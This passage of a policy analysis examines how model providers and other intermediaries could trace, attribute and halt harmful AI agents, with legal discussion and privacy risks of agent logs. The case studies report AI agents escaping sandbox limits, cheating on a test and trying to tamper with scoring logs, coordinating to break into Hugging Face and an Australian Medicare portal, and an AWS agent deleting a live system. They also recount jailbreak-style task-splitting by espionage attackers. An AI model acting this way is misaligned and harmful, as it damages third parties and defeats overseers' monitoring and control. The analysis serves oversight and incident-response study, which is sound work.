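The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that an innocent session that matched once is no more likely than any other to match again. This is probably too optimistic, because a support agent that deals with angry, talkative customers all day will show many of the listed features in every search. If 5% of the innocent sessions that matched the first time also matched the second time, five would remain instead of 0.2, and a double match would be right only about 11% of the time. Before relying on the method, a provider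 could measure the actual repeat rate by running searches for features that nobody had planted and counting how often the same accounts came up.

False matches also increase with the number of sessions searched, and the authority often doesn't know which provider the agent uses. If it asked five providers to search, each with 50,000 active sessions, one innocent session on average would match both of two independent searches, and a session that matched both would be the agent's about 38% of the time. At the 1.8% false-match rate from the hacking test, about 16 innocent sessions would match both searches even at a single provider.

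Chocron and colleagues present the result as a shortlist for human reviewers to check, much as security teams already work through automated alerts. This is reasonable, but at five minutes per session, checking 100 matches would take more than eight hours, and the reviewers would be reading the work of 100 people who had done nothing wrong. It would be better to run the second search before the review and read only the sessions that remain.

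The exact-text search largely avoids this problem because a random case number almost never appears in anyone else's session. It is therefore much better suited to an honest operator's malfunctioning agent than to a criminal's, and providers could reasonably adopt it without the other search.

### The comparison with geofence warrants

American police can already search many people's records to find one person. With a geofence warrant, they draw a boundary around a crime scene and require a company to find the phones that were inside it at the time. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, but witnesses and cameras suggested that the robber had been using a phone.

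Google gave the police the data in three steps. It first produced location records, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police selected nine, and Google provided two hours of those users' movements, including any outside the 150-metre radius. The police then selected three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

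On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to matter and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to consider whether each of the three steps was specific enough and supported by probable cause. The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on this yet.

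One hint about how that question could be answered comes from Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, who considered the second and third steps insufficiently specific, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). In those steps, the police chose whom to look at more closely without going back to the magistrate. Another hint is that the day after the decision, the Court set aside two other geofence warrant rulings and told the lower courts to reconsider them, as Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026) reported.

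The decision concerns phone locations, but part of its reasoning would also apply to prompts. The Court compared Google's location records to emails, documents and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. A long exchange with an AI agent seems at least as personal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation suggests that the ruling may also cover other data that apps collect. Until a court rules on prompts, an American provider would be wise to assume that police need a warrant to obtain a customer's prompts.

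Chocron and colleagues answer the privacy objection by keeping the whole search inside the provider. The authority supplies the canary and a time window, and doesn't see the content of unrelated sessions. Providers also already run automated safety checks on what customers send them, so one more classifier may not show them much that is new.

This is a good reason to prefer the method to handing over a block of logs, but it doesn't fully distinguish the method from a geofence warrant. Google also searched its own database, and the police saw only the users who matched. The number of matches that leave the company, and the form they leave in, matter more. The first step in *Chatrie* produced 19 users. A single search at the strict conversation setting would produce about 100, who would have nothing in common except the way their conversations read. If the provider passed on all 100, the authority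 would receive more people's data than the Virginia police did, with a weaker reason to suspect any of them.

A canary search has a clear advantage over a geofence warrant because it can be almost perfectly specific when matching exact text works, and the authority can repeat it when that fails. A geofence warrant covers whoever was nearby, and investigators can't repeat the robbery to narrow the list.

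*Chatrie* also shows how quickly police can come to rely on geofence warrants. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing location histories on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Model providers could similarly keep no prompts, which would protect every customer but also prevent canary searches of past sessions.

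### Handing the records over

Once a search has identified an account, someone must decide how much of its record to disclose. The U.S. Code sets different standards for different kinds of data. Investigators can obtain a customer's name, address, session times and card number with a subpoena, which doesn't always require a judge's approval. Other records about the account, apart from the contents of communications, usually require at least a court order. To get the order, investigators must present specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.

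Investigators generally need a warrant for contents, although the statute also lets them use a subpoena or court order for some stored material if they notify the customer. Congress wrote the original law in 1986 with email and remote data storage in mind. Prompts and outputs would probably count as contents, but it is unsettled how the law's categories apply to an AI agent's exchanges with a model.

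In an emergency, an American provider may disclose contents to the government without an order. According to FindLaw, the provider must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the government needs the information without delay. Disclosure is voluntary and has no deadline. The provision could apply if an agent were interfering with hospital equipment, but not if the agent were only stealing money.

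The EU's rules also distinguish between identity and content. For any criminal offence, a prosecutor can order a provider to disclose who holds an account. An order for prompts and outputs needs approval from a judge or court, and the offence must either carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes payment fraud and attacks on computer systems. The provider normally has ten days to respond. In an emergency, it has eight hours from receiving the order.

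The Regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, according to EU Monitor. Damage to critical infrastructure counts only if it would create such a threat. In an emergency, investigators who can't get approval in time may first order data to be preserved or ask for the account holder's identity, then seek approval within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must delete the data or restrict its use. This exception doesn't cover prompts.

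Eight hours is very fast for a cross-border legal request. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, expect the Regulation to work faster than older treaties because authorities can go directly to the provider instead of through a foreign government. However, the eight hours begin only after investigators have worked out which provider to ask, and usually which account. A provider can easily carry out an order to disclose account 48213, but the Regulation doesn't clearly provide for an order to find whichever account read a certain case number at 12:04. Its category of data for identifying a user covers internet addresses, port numbers and timestamps, with no mention of searching what people wrote.

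The Regulation also doesn't cover every company an agent uses. It excludes financial services, so investigators would need another way to get a bank's records. It covers services that store or process data for their users only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that saves its users' conversations probably qualifies. A model provider that answers a program's requests and saves nothing for the customer may not qualify, even if it keeps its own copy for 30 days to check for abuse.

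The system was also not ready everywhere when it started. The companion law requires providers to name a representative who can receive orders. In March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). On the day the Regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. Salgado and colleagues warn that without a named representative, an authority may not know where to send its order.

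A European order to an American model provider can also conflict with US law. The provider can object on that ground, and a court then weighs the interests of the two countries. The EU and the United States are negotiating an agreement that could prevent some of these conflicts. Until it exists, a contested order could take far longer than ten days.

### Acting on a match and correcting mistakes

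The model provider can protect other people without waiting for a court. It can slow down a session, ask the operator to confirm what the agent is doing, or suspend the account under its terms of service. It can do all of these without telling the victim who the customer is. In the hotel case, the owner mainly needs the messages to stop and may never need the customer's name.

The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. Chocron and colleagues leave it to providers and authorities to choose thresholds that suit the consequences of a false match. A unique case number in one session might justify an immediate suspension. A double match that is right 76% of the time might justify a short pause and a look at the session, but it shouldn't be enough to give the operator's name to the police, since roughly one operator in four would be innocent. A single match on ordinary features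 justifies little more than a second search.

People can challenge a mistake only if they find out about it. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, the authority must tell a person without undue delay that it obtained their data, although it can postpone or withhold the notice to protect an investigation. The person can then go to a court in the country that issued the order. Providers that ignore valid orders risk fines of up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover, so they have a reason to comply even when an order looks doubtful. They also usually receive a summary certificate rather than the order itself, which makes errors harder to spot. The U.S. Code doesn't require a government body to notify customers when it obtains records other than the contents of their communications.

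Someone whose session matched a canary by chance would have even less opportunity to object. The protocol requires the provider to keep each request secret from the operator, because a malicious operator would otherwise learn of the search. If the provider reviewed an innocent session and dropped it without sending anything to an authority, the laws above would probably not require anyone to inform the customer.

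Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept only authenticated requests, limit how many each authority can make, and record them all for audit. Cryptographic locks on the logs could enforce some of these limits. An auditor would also need to know how many sessions each search matched, how many of those sessions an employee read, and how often the suspected account turned out to be the wrong one. Providers could publish the totals without revealing individual cases. Google published yearly counts of the geofence warrants it received, which let the Supreme Court cite their growth.

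## How much does visibility help to stop a harmful agent?

A model provider can suspend an account in a moment, but this prevents only harm the agent has not yet done. If the provider had taken an afternoon to search its logs, it would have been too late for the ten gift cards, but it could still have prevented most of the abusive messages to the hotel.

### Four links in a chain

Four factors determine how much harm an intermediary can prevent, and a simple formula combines them. The values below are invented for illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

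| Link | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Chance that the agent's activity passes through an intermediary that cooperates | 0.8 |
| d | Chance that someone detects the harm | 0.5 |
| a | Chance that they attribute it to the right account or operator | 0.8 |
| s | Share of the harm that still lies ahead when they stop the agent | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four values gives the average share of harm prevented: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.19. The intermediaries would prevent only about a fifth of the harm, even though each link works at least half the time.

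| Change | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Perfect attribution (a = 1) | 0.24 |
| Faster action (s = 0.9) | 0.29 |
| Better detection (d = 0.9) | 0.35 |

Richer logs mainly improve attribution. If attribution already works 80% of the time, even perfect logs can prevent at most 25% more harm, while acting sooner could prevent 50% more. Logs can also improve detection, but only if a person or program reads them in time.

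A provider that keeps almost no logs would gain much more from a basic log than a provider with good logs would gain from adding detail. If a were 0.2, the result would be 0.05, and a basic log that raised a to 0.8 would quadruple that result.

In practice the links affect each other. An investigator who waits for more evidence may raise a from 0.8 to 0.95, but if the delay reduces s from 0.6 to 0.4, the result falls to 0.15. A company that can expel an agent from its own systems can do so without attribution, but this protects only that company.

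The averages can also hide a large difference between careless and malicious operators. Suppose half of all harmful agents belong to each group:

| Operators | c | d | a | s | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Malicious | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

If both groups cause equal harm, the overall result is 0.24 instead of 0.19, although the average of each link is the same as before. Nearly all of the benefit comes from stopping careless operators' agents. Multiplying the four averages would underestimate the total and greatly overestimate the protection against malicious operators.

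### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test because OpenAI had far more visibility than an outside intermediary normally has. OpenAI was the operator and the model provider, and had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off, and were not supposed to have direct internet access. Many looked for ways to cheat on the test. They got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke into its systems.

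| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet and exchange messages through a shared server | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the shared server's failure under heavy agent traffic | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server, and shuts it down |
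| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert at this point |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an attack | It doesn't know which model the agents used |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company has made the connection |
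| 19 July | A new alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | The two companies connect their investigations |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses an OpenAI conference talk to date the company's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. On either date, OpenAI was a worried customer asking about an attack by its own agents.

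Hugging Face's own security records allowed it to contain the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials.

They had to act quickly because the agents took under 13 hours, by OpenAI's count, to go from first gaining access to having administrator access across several groups of machines. The attack took place largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the earlier system was too slow.

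The attribution on 20 July came a week after the last action Hugging Face recovered, so it prevented none of the harm there. But it helped OpenAI understand what was happening on its own systems, where agents had again gained administrator access. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

More logging at OpenAI would probably not have led to an earlier halt. The company received its first security alert two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and it had proof six days before the break-in that agents had taken over a server. Stopping the June test might not have been enough, because the July agents were in later tests and used a different weakness. OpenAI would have had to keep all such tests paused until it understood how the agents were cooperating. According to its report, the leaders responsible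 for incident response did not appreciate the importance of the agents' messages at the time.

Someone reading the records might have anticipated the trouble by paying particular attention to agents stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These tasks made up 22% of the test (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages.

Real-time monitoring looks more promising than longer storage. OpenAI's "auto-review" system uses a second model to check risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI later ran the system on records from the incident, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. OpenAI offers the system to customers but had not used it in the tests.

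Records outside OpenAI could have helped identify the source of the activity. Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had recognised the name and had an agreed contact at OpenAI, the companies might have identified the source days earlier. That would have been too late for Hugging Face, but it could have prevented some of the later activity inside OpenAI.

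Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Greenblatt, a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised communication. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes roughly 700 agents coordinating to pursue goals they could not have achieved alone.

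Greenblatt also reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the program scoring their work. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its scoring and monitoring systems ultimately read. An activity log is much less useful if the agent can edit it, so the operator or provider needs to store a copy out of the agent's reach.

The investigators did not examine OpenAI's decisions in June and early July. According to METR's statement of scope, reposted by beSpacific (2026), they focused mostly on 7–13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what on-call staff knew and why they let the test continue.

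### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

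| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, uses for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
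| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

Nobody stopped this agent. It seems to have reached its goal within about an hour, so s was zero by the time anyone knew. The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister as saying that the data consisted of "aggregated medical statistics" and that the agent had not accessed any individual's medical records.

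OpenAI's stored records still mattered, because the company found the breach by reviewing billions of past runs. If it had deleted the records after 30 days, as it does by default with developers' prompts, it might never have discovered the breach. Services Australia would then still have had a weakness that another attacker could use.

But storage can't explain the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, or the further days before senior officials heard about it. A direct contact at the agency and a reporting deadline would have saved more of that time than a more detailed log.

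Some evidence of similar activity was also available outside OpenAI. Urlquery is a security service that opens a web address on a user's behalf and reports whether the page looks dangerous. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found tens of thousands of requests in urlquery's public records that agents apparently made to get around restrictions on their internet access. The clearer evidence begins on 6 March 2026, and similar requests continued until at least 16 September.

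On 20 and 21 June, agents used urlquery while trying to break into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent that breached Medicare had first tried to get data from the institute. Cable and colleagues found no sign that the attempts they saw had succeeded, though they could not see private scans. They linked the attempts to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, methods and timing.

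They published these findings on 23 September, three months after the attempts. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described additional attempts, which failed, against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, using the same records and those of a Portuguese web archive. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the security company Asymmetric had traced agents to 55 websites within days of starting to look.

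These intermediaries had kept enough information for outsiders to reconstruct much of the activity, but nobody seems to have looked for agents until other incidents became public. An automatic alert for unusual use of urlquery might have closed off one of the agents' routes in the spring, but keeping the same records for longer would not have.

### Espionage with a hosted model

In both OpenAI cases, the agents belonged to the model's developer. The espionage campaign with Claude Code, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, is closer to the situation most visibility proposals address, because an outside customer was misusing a hosted model. The group behind the campaign divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that the work was legitimate security testing.

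Anthropic said it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

In this case, the model provider, Anthropic, used its own records to stop the agent. It could see the prompts and the model's responses. Because it started from accounts on its own service, it didn't have to search for a provider or an account, as a victim would. Identifying the people behind the accounts was harder, but Anthropic could suspend the accounts without knowing who ran them.

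Logging by other intermediaries would probably have added little. A CDN might have seen suspicious requests to one target, and a compute provider might have seen a rented server contacting several organisations. Neither would ordinarily have seen the instructions that connected the targets. Anthropic had the best opportunity to act sooner, by recognising the pattern across separate sessions. It doesn't appear to have said how long the campaign had been running before it noticed the activity, so it is hard to estimate how much harm the bans prevented.

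A malicious operator can also divide the evidence between providers. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Each company would have seen only its own model's part of the work. If one had banned the operator, it would have needed to warn the other to prevent the work from continuing there.

### Could outside observers spot the agents?

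Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 people in fields such as AI security, open-source investigation and cybersecurity. The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring network traffic to model providers. They reasoned that capable agents increasingly depend on long computation while they run, and that only a few cloud companies worldwide can supply it. An agent can change its website, account or server, but it still has to contact a model.

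This method works best for an agent that runs somewhere it shouldn't. If a hospital's scheduling server starts contacting a model provider every few seconds, the hospital has good reason to investigate. It would have helped much less in the three incidents above. OpenAI's agents were running in OpenAI's environment, where calls to a model were normal. The espionage group used a popular programming tool, so its traffic would have looked like that of many software developers.

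Telling agents from people by their pace is even harder. Bollinger and colleagues list continuous activity at a speed no human could match, such as several days of uninterrupted programming, as a sign of an agent, but give it a low detection value because it is easy to mimic. A person can produce constant activity by running a simple script all night without any AI, and an agent can avoid detection by pausing overnight.

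The experts preferred to look at what an agent produces. They pointed to work that is far more thorough than the task requires, and to great technical skill applied to a trivial goal. The Medicare agent fits the second description well, since it broke into a government website while researching medical spending. That mismatch was the best warning sign, but the website's operator could see only the break-in, while OpenAI could also see the harmless task that led to it.

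Bollinger and colleagues suggest combining several weak signs through anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour. This requires a reliable idea of what is normal. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so a report that they were scanning a network may have seemed less alarming than it would have elsewhere. In a company that has just started using agents, a detector may instead flag most of what they do, because almost all of it is new.

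People may also stop paying attention. Several parts of the study found that operators check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 case in which an AWS coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, decided to delete and rebuild a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. A record of that decision would be useful afterwards, but to prevent the outage, someone had to question the decision before the agent acted.

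Bollinger and colleagues conclude that monitors using only open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the best evidence. They propose combining public sources with data-sharing arrangements between those companies and independent monitors. In their June 2026 paper, they noted that nobody had tested their framework on a confirmed incident. The urlquery findings three months later support both their view that outsiders can discover a great deal from public records and their doubt that outsiders can do so in time.

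### How long does a halt last?

A halt is final in the formula, but an operator who loses one service can often move to another. A well-documented example is McColo, a small Californian hosting company. In 2008, its customers ran servers that controlled several of the largest botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. On 11 November, two internet carriers disconnected McColo after a *Washington Post* reporter sent them evidence about its customers.

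Spam worldwide fell almost immediately, by about two-thirds according to several estimates. But the carriers had not repaired the hijacked computers, which were still waiting for instructions. McColo briefly regained a connection a few days later, and the operators of one botnet used it to move control elsewhere. Another botnet had a backup method for finding new control servers. By the second half of March 2009, Google was measuring as much spam as before the disconnection.

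If spam fell by two-thirds after the disconnection and then recovered steadily over four months, it was one-third lower on average during that time. By this rough calculation, the disconnection prevented about one and a third months' worth of spam, or 11% of a year's total. This was a large benefit from disconnecting one small company, but it was temporary, as the benefit often was when spam sellers lost their bank accounts.

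Harmful agents could recover faster than botnets. A botnet operator had to regain control of hundreds of thousands of computers, while an agent's operator may only need to copy a few files and switch model providers. If this takes ten minutes, banning one account may barely interrupt the agent.

However, a banned operator has to find another model that is good enough for the task. If only three companies offer suitable models and they warn each other about banned operators, moving becomes much harder. A government can go further and make a company withdraw a model, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, but this also cuts off all its lawful users.

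Stopping an agent can be worthwhile even if its operator returns. An agent halfway through stealing files may lose its access and have to start again, and the victim can fix the weakness in the meantime. The operator's return matters more for spam, fraud and harassment, where the operator can easily find new victims.

### Agents on private machines

If an agent runs an open-weight model on private hardware, c is zero at the model provider, so better logs there make no difference.

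How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do, and the Hugging Face incident provides some recent evidence. The company's staff first tried to investigate the attack with hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job they said would usually take days.

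This shows that an open-weight model could do demanding security work in July 2026, although analysing an attack is not the same as carrying one out. Hugging Face couldn't initially say whether the attacker had used a hosted or an open-weight model, so its specialists evidently considered both possible.

The hardware may be less of an obstacle than Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees suggested when they spoke of eight to sixteen specialised processors. A reader commented on Hugging Face's post that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, can run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of analysis. This is weak evidence, but if the comment is right, a determined individual could afford the equipment.

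Matching the scale of OpenAI's agents would take much more hardware. If a server with eight accelerators could run 50 agents at once, an operator would need 24 servers, or 192 accelerators, to run 1,200 agents. Few individuals own that many, but renting them for two and a half days at $2.50 per accelerator per hour would cost about $29,000. The compute provider could then close the operator's account if a victim complained, but would have little reason to suspect such a small customer beforehand.

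The model that led the attack was also unusual. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model trained to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. An open-weight model that can analyse logs may not be able to lead such an attack. However, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so this difference may not protect anyone for long. OpenAI tells companies to treat deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

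Visibility would help less if more agents ran locally. If the share of harmful activity that passes through cooperating intermediaries fell from 80% to 50%, the first example's result would drop from 0.19 to 0.12. Perfect attribution would then raise it only to 0.15.

The targets of an attack would still have their own records if the agent were run locally. Hugging Face detected the agents from activity on its own systems, and those alerts would have looked much the same if the model had been running on a private computer. Against local agents, a company probably gains more from fast alerts, staff who can respond at weekends and the authority to disconnect its own machines than from any logs a model provider could keep. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford this. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email, even though it has a security centre that operates around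 the clock.

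## What do the records reveal about the people behind the agents?

A log that could help to trace one harmful agent also records what everyone else used the same service for. Chan and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposals, arguing that as agents take over people's shopping, booking and correspondence, information about an agent "might be tantamount to information about the users". This information may also be easier to collect. Someone who uses an agent to plan a house move gives the whole plan to one model provider, under one account, when it would otherwise be scattered among a landlord, a bank, a removal firm and a phone company.

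Chan and colleagues make the same point about compute providers. A handful of companies dominate that market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. This part of the argument is weaker, because compute providers ordinarily don't see what an agent is asked to do. A model provider may see both the task and the reason for it. For example, someone might search online for a flat near the station, but tell an agent that she wants it before her husband gets home on the 14th.

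The records also cover people who never chose to use an agent. An agent that sorts an inbox sends its model provider the words of everyone who wrote to that inbox.

### One week of a personal agent

Metadata can be revealing even without content. In the invented example below, Elena's personal agent runs on its provider's machines. The provider logs only the time, the website and the amount of data the agent sends and receives.

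| Time | What the log contains | What someone might infer | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 07:10 | Two clinics that treat depression, then a health insurer | Elena is looking for treatment | She is comparing prices for her brother |
| Tuesday, 22:45 | Her bank, then two payday lenders, with 3 MB sent to one of them | She is short of money and has applied for a loan | She is helping a friend to apply |
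| Wednesday, 09:00 | An online pharmacy, at the same time as last Wednesday | She takes a regular medicine | The agent orders for her mother |
| Thursday, 13:20 | Three divorce lawyers | Her marriage is in trouble | She is a journalist writing about legal fees |
| Friday, 18:05 | 40 pages on a flat rental site, then a storage company | She is moving out | Her lease is ending |
| Saturday, 08:30 | A school's website for parents and a child maintenance calculator | She has a child and expects to live apart from the other parent | The agent followed a link from Thursday's search |

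Each entry has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that Elena is ill, in debt and about to leave her husband. A lender could refuse her a loan on that basis. If her husband saw the log, he might learn of her plans before she had found somewhere safe to live.

As the last entry suggests, an agent may open dozens of pages that its user never asked for, so a single visit reveals less about Elena than if she had made it herself. This gives her some privacy, but it also makes false conclusions about her more likely, and she can't correct those she doesn't know about.

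### How much can metadata give away?

*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that software can find patterns in metadata that reveal sensitive content, and that people use the word "metadata" very loosely. It gives these as reasons why a common defense of mass surveillance, that metadata is less invasive than content, is at least partly flawed.

*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) tested the argument on real phone records. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that copied the numbers, times and lengths of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages from their phone logs. The researchers matched about a third of a large sample of the numbers to names or businesses through automated searches of free online directories.

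The researchers then looked for sensitive facts about individual volunteers. One had called a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor, which suggested an irregular heartbeat. MindBlog (2016) lists other inferences, including a relapse of multiple sclerosis, an abortion and a plan to grow marijuana. The researchers used public sources to confirm the heart condition and that one volunteer owned a rifle. The subjects were too sensitive to ask the other volunteers about, so the study shows that such inferences are possible but not how often they are right. Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers' warning that the dataset was "small and unrepresentative".

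The volunteers supplied fewer than 2,000 records each on average. The agent in the earlier storage estimate, which calls its model 10,000 times a day, would produce five times as many in one day. But most of those calls would be for the same few tasks, so each would reveal less about the person than a phone call does.

A records search can also spread to other people. US intelligence analysts could start with one suspect's phone records, then collect those of the suspect's contacts and of the contacts' contacts. The researchers estimated that this could reach about 25,000 people, though Mutchler noted that a shorter time window would reduce the number (Stanford News, 2016). An investigation that followed every person and agent that a harmful agent had exchanged messages with would spread in the same way, and a shorter window would limit that too.

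Removing names from the records offers limited protection. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, only the shop, the day and the price. The researchers asked how many purchases an outsider needed to know to single out one person's record. If the outsider knows that Scott visited a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on the 24th, and only one record contains both visits, that record is Scott's. The outsider can then see all his other purchases in the data.

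Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Also knowing the approximate prices raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average. Women were slightly easier to single out than men (93% versus 89%), and people with high incomes were slightly easier to single out than people with low incomes (93% versus 88%).

The researchers then blurred the data by grouping the shops into areas of 350, the dates into 15-day periods and the prices into broad bands. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten still singled out more than 80%. Blurring therefore protects people only from an outsider who knows very few of their purchases.

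Other researchers objected in *Science* that a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the whole population, and that better anonymisation methods exist than the ones this study tested. Both points are fair. An outsider also has to know the four purchases, but many people who might want to look Elena up, such as her husband or her employer, already know where she was on four occasions. An agent identifier that stays the same from site to site would expose her in the same way, even if it never contained her name.

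Some information leaks even if no one reads the logs. Encryption hides the text sent between a user and a model, but a network observer, such as an internet provider, can still see the size and timing of the data. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested 28 commercial models to see whether this was enough to reveal a conversation's topic. The researchers sent each model up to 21,716 queries, mixing 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering with 11,716 unrelated questions.

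For many of the models, the study's software picked out 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even in a simulation where other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. An observer using it would miss most of the people who asked about money laundering but could be fairly confident about those it caught. The study used single questions on one topic, so it doesn't show whether an agent's long series of calls would be easier or harder to read. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI, Microsoft and some other providers added protections that reduce the leak but don't remove it.

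*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that leaks of this kind arise because designers put efficiency first, which gives different kinds of activity different traffic patterns, and not because encryption is flawed. If that is right, a provider that stores nothing can reduce but not eliminate what others learn about its customers.

### Theft

Since 1994, US law has required phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several phone companies and may have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

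The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed much of this the next month. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about surveillance requests. Officials later counted nine affected companies in the United States.

Phone companies keep call records for billing, so the hackers could have stolen those even if no wiretap law existed. But the information about surveillance requests existed only because of the arrangements for lawful access. A foreign government could use it to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. Similarly, a criminal could use a model provider's file of requests from investigators to learn whether anyone had noticed their agents.

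AI companies have their own security failures. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

### New uses for old records

A company may also find a second use for records it collected for safety. Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, and more than 140 million people supplied one. Twitter then let advertisers use these details to target them. In 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty to settle the US government's case.

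Governments do this too. In 2021, German police investigating a fatal fall outside a restaurant in Mainz obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca, an app for tracing coronavirus infections. German law prohibited this use of the data, and the prosecutors later apologised.

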